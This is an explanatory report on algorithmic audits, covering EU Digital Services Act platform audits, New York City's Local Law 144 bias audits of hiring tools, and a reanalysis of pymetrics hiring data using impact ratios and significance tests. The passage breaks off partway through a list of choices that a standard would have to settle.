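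The YouTube report that Google (2024) published includes management's list of the duties it believed it had met. For Article 27(3), EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the options, determined that a user's choice influenced the main parameters of the system, and reached a positive conclusion. The implied criterion is that the choice must have some influence. EY's statement of the finding doesn't give a number of accounts or recommendations, and Solarova and colleagues object that it doesn't quantify the influence.

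Recommendations can change between visits even if the user does nothing, so an auditor who looked at only one account before and after turning off personalisation would see different videos whether the option had a small or a large effect. Suppose the auditor instead creates 100 pairs of accounts with identical viewing histories and finds that, on average, 14 of each pair's top 20 videos are the same. The auditor then turns off personalisation on one account in each pair. If the average overlap falls to 13, the option hardly does anything, but if it falls to 3, the option changes most of the list.

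| Service | Auditor | What the auditor examined | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Recommendations before and after a change of options | Positive |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY | Whether the options were available and easy to reach | Positive |
| TikTok | KPMG | Whether the options altered recommendations throughout the audited period | Negative, for lack of sufficient evidence |

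TikTok's worse result doesn't show that its options worked less well, because KPMG asked a harder question than EY and admitted that it couldn't get enough evidence on all the changes TikTok had made to its system. Solarova and colleagues found that auditors gave negative conclusions when they acknowledged such limits, but gave positive ones to unsupported claims of compliance. They read only the public versions of four reports, so EY may have described more thorough tests in confidential annexes. Even so, readers can't use the published conclusions to compare the platforms.

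EY also applied different criteria to different clients. Platforms must not show minors advertising based on profiling if they know "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. At Meta, EY took this certainty to mean the age users had stated. At YouTube, EY reported that the company's system sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no accuracy figure.

Platforms can also give wrong information about their own algorithms. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to certain test accounts, although those accounts had never commented on anything. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises auditors for failing to set criteria, testing little and being surprisingly reluctant to test recommender systems. Its main examples are EY's audits of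 Facebook and YouTube.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

KPMG, one of the main firms in this market, compared the public reports from the first two rounds. It has an interest in how the audits look, but its figures aren't especially flattering.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 84% | 83% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
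| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinion is not very informative, because a single failure makes it negative. If a company had a 6% chance of failing each of 30 unrelated duties, it would have an 84% chance of failing at least one. In 2025 only the pornography site Stripchat got a fully positive opinion.

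In 2025, the duty with the highest share of negative audit conclusions, 43%, was a specific one: telling people promptly what the platform has decided about content they reported and how they can challenge the decision. For the much vaguer duty to mitigate systemic risks, only 9% of conclusions were negative, while 43% were positive with comments and auditors couldn't reach a conclusion in 17% of cases. The more likely explanation seems to be that auditors find failures more easily when the law defines them, though platforms may also be better at managing systemic risks than at sending notifications.

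The improvement between the two rounds is also hard to interpret. The share of negative conclusions on recommender systems fell from 13–25%, depending on the duty, to zero. KPMG attributes the earlier failures to insufficient controls, so companies may have improved their records and checks more than the options they offer users. Many still gave too little detail about how their systems weight different factors. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) lists recommender transparency among the topics on which its auditors made recommendations.

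Comparisons between services are even less reliable. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions in 2024 to the highest share of any service in 2025, but its auditor gave conclusions on whole articles of the law, and KPMG counted each conclusion once for every duty in the article. X received no negative conclusions on individual duties in 2025, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open Commission investigations. EY responded to the same problem at Facebook and Instagram by giving no overall opinion. X's result appears inconsistent with the regulation, which reserves a negative overall opinion for companies with at least one negative conclusion.

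Companies were still publishing the 2026 reports at the start of December, so there is no complete count yet. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the consultancy FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites, but FTI rejected the argument. Scott and Jahangir also point out a gap in TikTok's risk assessment. The company had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear whether these were all the AI-generated videos on the platform, so nobody can calculate what share TikTok finds.

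### Audits and the Commission's investigations

In the first round, auditors gave no opinion on how AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok managed systemic risks, because the Commission was already investigating those platforms. The European Contact Group, an industry body that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had advised auditors to withhold an opinion in many such cases because, it said, the Commission might hold evidence the auditor hadn't seen. Albert suspects that the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed with them.

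FTI ignored this advice when it audited X. It concluded that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and the risk that the Commission would disagree with them. X then replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation.

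The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties. When Albert wrote later that month, the Commission had not decided whether X had broken the rules on systemic risk, so the fine neither confirmed nor contradicted FTI's most important findings. The Commission has also fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. The 2024 audit gave no opinion that the Commission could have relied on or contradicted about how AliExpress managed systemic risks.

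According to Albert, the Commission bases such decisions on its own legal findings, and audits only add to the factual background. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how the Commission and national authorities still used the first audits and risk assessments to identify the most prominent and recurrent risks.

### The large accounting firms and the case for waiting

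Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, predicted several of these problems before the first reports came out. They argue that the law leaves large accounting firms to decide what an algorithmic audit is. Companies propose benchmarks, auditors comment on them, and the two sides revise them the following year, which Terzis and colleagues call "benchmark-as-we-go". Researchers and civil society have little say. Companies can look for an auditor with easy benchmarks, and a firm that earns fees from auditing a company's accounts may hesitate to criticise its algorithms. After publishing its first draft, the Commission added the sentence that admits financial auditors, and Terzis and colleagues read it as an invitation to the "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). They expect the same firms to seek conformity assessment work under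 the EU's AI Act.

They also worried about a clause that lets auditors leave out whatever they can't audit, as long as they explain why. They expected firms to use it to avoid difficult social questions. Auditors have since withheld opinions on systemic risk, but they cited the Commission's investigations as the reason, not the difficulty of the subject.

The first two rounds support much of this argument. Three firms did almost all the early audits, and X replaced a critical auditor with one that could be expected to say less. Auditors reached many negative conclusions on specific duties, so the fear that they would not dare to criticise their clients looks exaggerated. It is more plausible for systemic risk, where only FTI reached a negative conclusion in the first round.

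There is still a reasonable case for letting practice develop before standardising the metrics. Terzis and colleagues accept that good methods may need to be invented, because platforms change quickly and few studies have compared ways of auditing them. Solarova and colleagues, who want auditors to simulate users and measure how algorithms respond, warn that too much standardisation could produce rigid rules that don't suit every platform. Companies raised a related objection to the required level of assurance. Google told the Commission that auditors would apply it inconsistently in such a new field, and Booking.com said that other sectors usually reserve it for highly quantitative subjects.

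The rules on minors show how a criterion can emerge after audits have begun. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines under which a user's stated age is not sufficient for age assurance. This is stricter than the approach EY had accepted from Meta under the advertising rule. By 2026 most companies were comparing their child protection measures with these guidelines.

Waiting to standardize tests makes most sense for duties such as protecting public debate, where people disagree even about what to measure. It makes less sense for Article 27(3), because the Commission could require every auditor to use the same paired-account procedure and report the overlap, without setting a pass mark. For audit practice to improve, auditors would also need to publish their methods, and KPMG found that in 2025 some reports still didn't consistently state how the auditors had tested each duty.

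## New York City's law on hiring tools: one required number and no pass mark

Auditors under the Digital Services Act choose most of their own tests, but New York City prescribes one calculation for hiring software. Every auditor has to perform it and every employer has to publish it, though the city did not set a result that a tool has to achieve. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) created the duty to audit, and a city agency set the formula in rules issued in April 2023, three months before enforcement began. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

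### The tools, the audit and the notice

The law covers "automated employment decision tools". These are programs that use statistics or machine learning to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two companies buy the same program and one gives its score the most weight while the other treats it as one of several equal factors, only the first needs an audit.

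Before using a tool, the employer needs a bias audit that is less than a year old. It must publish a summary on its website with the impact ratios and the number of applicants in each category. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Fines reach $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

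The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not be employed by the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not license auditors. The vendor can commission an audit of its own tool, but the employer is still responsible for making sure the tool has been audited.

### The impact ratio

If a tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates two numbers for each category:

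- Selection rate = applicants selected ÷ all applicants in the category
- Impact ratio = the category's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected category

Auditors do this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. In this invented example, 600 people apply and the tool selects 272:

| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
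|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 320 | 156 | 48.8% | 1.00 |
| Women | 280 | 116 | 41.4% | 0.85 |
| White | 400 | 192 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Black | 200 | 80 | 40.0% | 0.83 |
| White men | 240 | 120 | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| White women | 160 | 72 | 45.0% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 80 | 36 | 45.0% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 120 | 44 | 36.7% | 0.73 |

An auditor who looked at sex and race only separately would miss the lowest ratio, that of Black women. That ratio matters because federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, under what is known as the four-fifths rule. The rule is not the legal test for discrimination. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls it "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits*. New York City's law requires auditors to calculate the ratio but does not adopt the 0.8 threshold.

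Some tools score applicants and leave the employer to decide whom to interview. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each category's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above the median. A category's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any category.

Few employers are likely to use the median score as their cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio for women is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 16 men and 4 women, women's selection rate is a quarter of men's. Gerchick and colleagues therefore want auditors to report disparities at every point in the distribution of scores.

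The rules don't require a statement of uncertainty either, and the Department's example shows why one would help. In the example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Two of the four women in the category "Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander" score above the median, which gives them an impact ratio of 0.67. If one more scored above it, the ratio would be 1.00. Auditors may leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data, but this one makes up 2.4%.

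### What the rules leave open

In the same example, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish this and keep using the tool, because the law "does not require any specific actions" after a bad result, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's Q&A for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Other laws against discrimination still apply.

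The law doesn't require auditors to check whether a tool predicts who will do the job well. A program that picked applicants at random would be useless for hiring, but in a large sample its impact ratios would be close to 1. Auditors only have to compare applicants by sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool could reject nearly everyone over 50 or most disabled applicants and still have perfect ratios. Groves and colleagues studied the public comments on the draft rules and found that industry lobbying had contributed to these omissions.

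The auditor normally has to use historical data, meaning records of how the tool assessed real candidates. These records can come from several employers that hired for quite different jobs. An employer can rely on such a pooled audit if it contributed some of its own data or has never used the tool. It can also limit the data to one region or period, though the audit should explain why. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data. The Department does not define what counts as significant or how to produce test data, because it wanted to leave room for good practice to develop. It does, however, forbid auditors from using software to guess an applicant's race or sex when that information is missing.

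### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, and the team then asked employers to correct any errors. The 267 employers with open jobs covered by the law accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices, so a lack of vacancies does not explain the low numbers.

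Outsiders still can't say how many of the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such a tool, some may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs, and some may have put the audit where no student found it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. A year of daily violations at the highest rate would cost $547,500, but a discrimination case can cost far more, and a published audit with a low impact ratio might help the plaintiff. The published results are therefore hard to generalise from. In the study's 13 distinct reports, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8, but employers with worse results may have kept them private or stopped using the tool.

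Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that they had trouble getting the data they needed and feared that vague rules would let bad actors pick favourable data, as Gerchick and colleagues report. Data is hard to get partly because most employers lease their tools. The vendor holds the training data and the details of how the model works, but the law puts duties only on the employer.

### What the published audits contain

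Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, for a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. This took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register and some employers replaced their old audit with the new one at the same web address.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the high ratios in *Null Compliance*, because those reports contained about 30 ratios each and one low ratio is enough to count an audit in the 53%. None of the low ratios came from a comparison by sex alone.

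In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1. The formula rules this out, because no category can have a higher selection rate than the most selected one. Even with a one-line formula, auditors evidently made different calculations, because they interpreted the rules differently when deciding which categories could serve as the comparator. For instance, if an auditor does not use a very small group as the comparator, that group's own ratio can exceed 1.

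The data varied even more. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the researchers couldn't identify the source for the other 9%. Some test data consisted of applicant scores from a random-number generator, so the resulting ratios didn't measure how the tool treats people. Pooling historical data across employers made it hard to tell whose applicants an audit described. For example, JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and these audits probably draw on some of the same analyses. A JetBlue applicant can't tell from such an audit how JetBlue's own use of the tool affects its applicants.

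Many applicants don't state their race or sex. The rules leave them out of the ratios and require only a count of them, and 83% of the audits were missing this information for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing information could change a group's selection rate. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants were selected and *x* applicants are missing the information, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

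Suppose the employer in the table above also had 100 applicants of unknown race. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 80 out of 300, or 26.7%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.83 to 0.56. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.25, and Black applicants would be the most selected group. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that the researchers could check might actually be below 0.8. On the more realistic assumption that the missing applicants have the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure falls to 28%, which is still high enough to make many good results doubtful.

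### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Department had reviewed 32 companies with published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

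In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt write that these 17 potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methodology, and public posting. Both work for DCI Consulting, which carries out many of the bias audits. The Department declined to investigate the potential violations fully. All 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified employers with published audits, so the result doesn't cover employers that hadn't published one.

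The Department had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office, so the difference between one and 17 doesn't prove that the rules are ambiguous. A more careful review might have found most of the same problems.

The Department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the Department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The Comptroller found that the Department had the power to investigate on its own initiative but rarely used it. Wright and colleagues had assumed that the law gave it no such power.

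The Department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, review bias audits more thoroughly and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it refused to find out why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It cited limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak, because an agency that relies on complaints and receives few of them would have little evidence either way.

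### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, propose a stricter procedure based on their work under Local Law 144. They all work for BABL AI, another of the most active auditors in New York, so they would gain commercially if more companies needed such audits.

A "criterion audit" is modeled on financial auditing. An independent auditor determines whether a system meets a law or standard by checking it against a public list of criteria, all of which the system must satisfy. Each criterion should be verifiable enough for the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion. The company submits evidence, and the auditor verifies it, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation. The auditor then publishes a finding on each criterion and an overall outcome.

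For Local Law 144, Lam and colleagues wrote criteria on the impact ratios, on governance and on the company's assessment of risks. Some go well beyond the city's rules:

| Subject | City's rules | Criterion audit |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the data | No limit | Within one year of the analysis |
| Uncertainty | Nothing required | Error estimates for the impact ratios |
| Ratio below 0.8 | No action required | Company has to justify the disadvantage |
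| Settings of the tool | Nothing required | Company discloses those that affect outcomes |
| Guessing race or sex | Forbidden | Allowed if the company justifies the method |
| Responsibility for bias | Nothing required | A person or committee with influence over the product |

The criteria on uncertainty and settings would solve some of the problems that Gerchick and colleagues found. An auditor can easily check whether a report gives error estimates, but several criteria depend on judgements that are much harder to make unambiguously, such as whether a justification is "appropriate" or a risk assessment "sufficiently rigorous". Two auditors could agree that a tool has a ratio of 0.6 for Black women but disagree about whether the company has explained it well enough. The framework has no minimum ratio either. Its auditors check the company's own analysis of the tool rather than running their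 own, although Lam and colleagues' general framework permits direct testing.

As long as Local Law 144 requires only a few ratios, auditors who ask for more risk losing clients, because companies can look for a more lenient auditor. Accountants call this opinion shopping, and it is also possible under the Digital Services Act. Financial auditors face the same pressure, but they work under established independence rules and give opinions with fixed meanings.

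### The law as a first step

Despite its faults, the law made one number public and roughly comparable. Without it, Gerchick and colleagues could not have combined the results of 11 auditing firms into one dataset or noticed that the firms calculated the ratio differently. Nobody could build such a dataset from the first European audits of recommender systems. Wright and colleagues also credit the law with creating a market for auditors and making more information about hiring tools available.

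The law may have affected employers even when nobody enforced it. Some stopped using the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). It is unclear whether this helped applicants, since employers don't have to publish impact ratios for human recruiters, who may be more or less biased than the software.

Making 0.8 the pass mark would probably backfire while employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, because those with low ratios would have an even stronger reason to decide that it doesn't. A pass mark would also reward auditors who pool data until a low ratio disappears. It would make more sense to start with some of the smaller changes that Gerchick and colleagues recommend, such as a public register, a standard format, clear rules on pooling, and error ranges that allow for missing data.

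### Changes in 2026

So far in 2026, the enforcement agency has changed more than the audit has. The 2023 rules still appear to govern the calculation. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) only requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring.

The Department has more money, more staff, a new research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. The law firm WilmerHale's November alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). Better enforcement could remedy some of the failings that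 the Comptroller found, but under the present rules it would mainly produce more audits with the same gaps in their data.

In Illinois, by contrast, the Human Rights Act has since January 2026 prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of AI use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

On 5 October the New York City Council held a hearing on ten AI bills. One, Introduction 2602, would require third-party validation before anyone could market, sell or deploy an AI system, according to Tomkowitz (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that opposes the requirement. Tomkowitz also objects that several of the bills would make companies comply with standards that don't exist yet. The Chamber has an interest in lighter regulation, but this objection is serious. Auditors under Local Law 144 had a written formula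 and worked examples, and still calculated the ratio in different ways. They would have even less guidance for validating AI systems in general.

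## One hiring vendor measured in two ways: the pymetrics data

New York City's rules let auditors pool applicants from several employers before calculating an impact ratio. Data from pymetrics, a hiring software vendor, show how much that choice can matter. The company's researchers and a university team it paid both reported results that satisfied the four-fifths rule. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) then applied the same rule to about 4.2 million applications. The recommendations passed when pooled, but about one in ten of the testable positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants.

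### How pymetrics screened applicants

Employers sent applicants to the pymetrics website to play short online games. The twelve core games came from published psychological experiments and measured traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. According to *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019), pymetrics designed them so that scores would not correlate with membership of a protected group. It built a model for each client in four steps:

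1. At least 50 of the client's current employees in the role played the games.
2. A data scientist trained a model to distinguish these employees from a sample of other players.
3. The data scientist ran the model on a separate test set, usually more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex, with equal numbers from each group. If any group's pass rate was below four-fifths of the highest, pymetrics looked for a fairer model or abandoned the attempt.
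4. The model scored real applicants and recommended some of them, on average 58% per position. Recruiters were unlikely to look at the others.

Applicants could not retake the games for 330 days. If they applied for another position in that time, pymetrics used their old results.

### The external audit and the company's own analysis

In summer 2020, computer scientists from Northeastern University checked whether pymetrics tested its models as promised. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues call this a "cooperative audit" because the auditors were outsiders who could read the source code and internal manuals. pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university before seeing the findings, and it could not veto publication. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though the auditors write that these four did not alter the methods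 or results.

The auditors examined the code and records of seven completed models. They received the underlying data for only one, so most of their work concerned that model. The code applied the four-fifths rule correctly, and the models did not use race or sex as inputs. The auditors also tried to produce a biased model by feeding in doctored employee data, but the fairness test caught every attempt. No software prevented a careless data scientist from releasing a model without testing it. pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable.

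The auditors found one potential problem in how pymetrics handled unfinished games. It replaced each missing value with the median for all players, although some groups had more missing values than others and played differently. The auditors tried other ways of filling in the missing values, and the model still passed.

In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, their report to the company, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to limits on the audit's scope. The auditors had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex. They also did not examine the company's yearly checks of models already in use. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the audit as an example of accountable AI done well. The auditors' access and openness deserve that praise, but they tested the model on past players rather than the people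 who later applied for the job.

The company's own researchers studied about 400,000 real applicants whom 60 models had screened for 26 employers in 2019 and 2020. The average impact ratio was 0.93 for Black compared with White applicants, 0.97 for Hispanic compared with White applicants and 0.98 for women compared with men. Results for individual jobs could have been worse than these averages. The standard deviation of the Black–White ratio was 0.10, so if the ratios roughly followed a bell curve, about one model in ten had a ratio below 0.8.

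### The same rule for each position

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Across the pooled applications, the models recommended 58.3% of White, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 52.5 ÷ 58.3, or 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But with more than 150,000 applications from Black candidates, chance can't explain a gap of almost six percentage points.

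The rule comes from federal guidelines issued in 1978. The text published by the EEOC (2024), the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, refers to "the total selection process for a job". Bommasani and colleagues therefore argue that auditors should test each position separately. They count a position as having adverse impact on a group if it meets two conditions:

- The group's impact ratio is below 0.8.
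- The difference is statistically significant, with a *z* of at least 1.96.

The second condition uses a standard test for comparing two proportions:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group, *s*₂ is the selection rate of the group being tested, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants in those groups, and *p* is the selection rate of the two groups together. If both groups had the same chance of selection, *z* would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time.

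An invented example with two jobs shows what pooling can do:

| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Impact ratio, White | Impact ratio, Black | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 2.15 |
| Job 2 | 50 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 2.15 |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Job 1 has adverse impact on Black applicants and job 2 has adverse impact on White applicants, but an auditor who sees only the pooled figures would find no difference between the two groups.

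In the real data, Bommasani and colleagues tested only positions for which at least 30 applicants had stated their race, which left 772 for the analysis of Black applicants. Both conditions were met in 136 of them (17.6%). After a correction for the number of tests, 82 (10.6%) remained, and these positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black candidates. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions had adverse impact after the correction, and these positions received 14.7% of applications. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most selected group in these positions, about 11,500 more applications from Black candidates and 29,300 more from Asian candidates would have advanced.

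The affected positions received more applications than average, perhaps partly because a disparity is easier to detect in a large sample. The same ratio might not be statistically significant for a position with few applications.

Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, compares the pattern to a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). The invented example follows this pattern, but the real data fit it only partly. After the correction, only four positions had adverse impact on White applicants, compared with 82 for Black applicants. Pooling seems mainly to have hidden the largest gaps by combining those positions with many others where the gap was smaller.

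### Two different overall ratios

The paper also gives an "aggregate" impact ratio of 0.839 for Black applicants, although the pooled selection rates imply 0.90. The 0.90 compares two overall selection rates, while the 0.839 is an average of ratios across positions, each calculated against the group the model selected most often for that position. That group was not always White, so White applicants have a ratio of 0.962 on this measure rather than 1.

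In the invented example, too, the two jobs' ratios average 0.85 for Black applicants and 0.88 for White applicants, even though both groups have a pooled ratio of 1. If an audit report gives only "the impact ratio" for several jobs, readers therefore cannot tell how the auditor calculated it.

### Correction for multiple comparisons

An auditor who tests hundreds of positions will find some statistically significant differences by chance. If none of the 772 positions had a real disparity, one comparison in each at the 5% level would still flag about 39 of them. Also requiring a ratio below 0.8 would remove some of those.

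Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results below 5%. Each test has a *p*-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance. The auditor ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit of 0.05 × rank ÷ number of tests. The auditor then finds the largest *p*-value that doesn't exceed its limit, and counts that result and all those ranked before it as significant.

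Job 1 in the example has a *p*-value of about 0.032, so it is significant if the auditor tests nothing else. In a batch of 772 positions, that *p*-value would be within its limit only at rank 493 or later, so job 1 would normally remain significant only if nearly 500 positions had *p*-values about as small or smaller. An auditor hired by the employer would therefore report adverse impact in job 1, while an auditor hired by the vendor to examine all its positions probably would not, even though the employer's data are the same.

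Both approaches are defensible. The correction helps estimate how common the problem is across a vendor's clients. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, because the EEOC can investigate a single employer.

### Smaller groups, single applicants and single decisions

The Northeastern auditors had agreed to leave out combinations of race and sex, but Bommasani and colleagues included them. They found that 43.8% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 25.87% for all Black applicants, because dividing people into more groups tends to raise the highest selection rate and so lower the other groups' ratios. The result still suggests that leaving these combinations out of the audit was an important omission.

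Bommasani and colleagues also followed individual applicants across employers. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. As a rough comparison, if each application had an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, the average in the data, about 3% of these applicants would be rejected all four times. Using each position's actual rejection rate, the researchers confirmed that repeated rejection was more common than chance would predict. In an earlier experiment, other researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and the rate of repeated rejection was close to chance.

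The difference probably arose because pymetrics reused each applicant's game results and sometimes used the same model for several employers. The data also can't rule out that the rejected applicants were less suitable for all these jobs. In a simulation of 939 applicants and 495 models, every applicant received at least 52 recommendations, so no applicant was rejected by every model. Impact ratios, whether pooled or per position, don't show whether the same people are rejected repeatedly.

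*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes auditing each decision separately. The auditor changes the candidate's protected characteristics, and any features closely linked to them, to match the advantaged group, then runs the model again. If the outcome changes, the auditor flags the decision. Barach tested the method on census data about income and on the reoffending data that ProPublica had analysed, not on hiring decisions. The method would be hard to apply to pymetrics, whose models used only gameplay, because an auditor would first have to work out which gameplay features are linked to race. It can't detect the effect of any linked feature that the auditor misses.

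### Missing data and other limits

About 60% of applicants in the pymetrics data have no recorded race. In 2020, pymetrics told the Northeastern auditors that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey. Employers could stop pymetrics from collecting demographic data, which probably explains much of the difference. If so, the results are least informative about the employers that did this. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the people and positions affected. This seems likely for the total, but in any one position, leaving out applicants with no recorded race could raise or lower the ratio, as in the New York audits.

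The data end in 2022, and another company bought pymetrics in August of that year, so the results may not describe its current products. Each position has one result for the whole period. pymetrics said it withdrew models that failed its yearly checks, but a withdrawn model would still count in these results. Some applicants were outside the United States, and London was the most common city, so American law would not apply to every position.

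The researchers also had no measure of job performance, which is a more basic limit. Under the federal guidelines, an employer can defend a procedure that has adverse impact by showing that it is valid for the job. The employer should also look for an equally valid alternative with less impact. Adverse impact in 82 positions is therefore a reason to investigate but does not prove that there were 82 violations.

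Other researchers can't easily check the analysis, because the agreement with pymetrics prohibited sharing the data and ended access in December 2025. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will make other vendors less willing to provide data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.

### What a standard would have to fix

The four-fifths rule looks like a complete metric, but a standard based on it would still have to settle four choices:

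1. **Unit of analysis.** Bommasani and colleagues recommend testing each position, but pooling is still useful when a position has few applicants. The federal guidelines allow evidence from a longer period, or from similar use elsewhere, when the numbers are too small to be reliable. A standard could require results for each position and allow pooling only below a set size.
2. **Minimum sample.** Suppose 10 of 15 White applicants and 5 of 15 Black applicants pass. The ratio is 0.50, but *z* is only 1.83, so the position would not count as having adverse impact even though it meets the minimum of 30 applicants. A standard should set a minimum for each group and have auditors report "not enough data" below it, so that nobody mistakes a small sample for a pass.
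3. **Significance rule.** The standard has to set the significance level and specify whether auditors correct for multiple comparisons. If they do, it also has to define which positions belong to the same batch.
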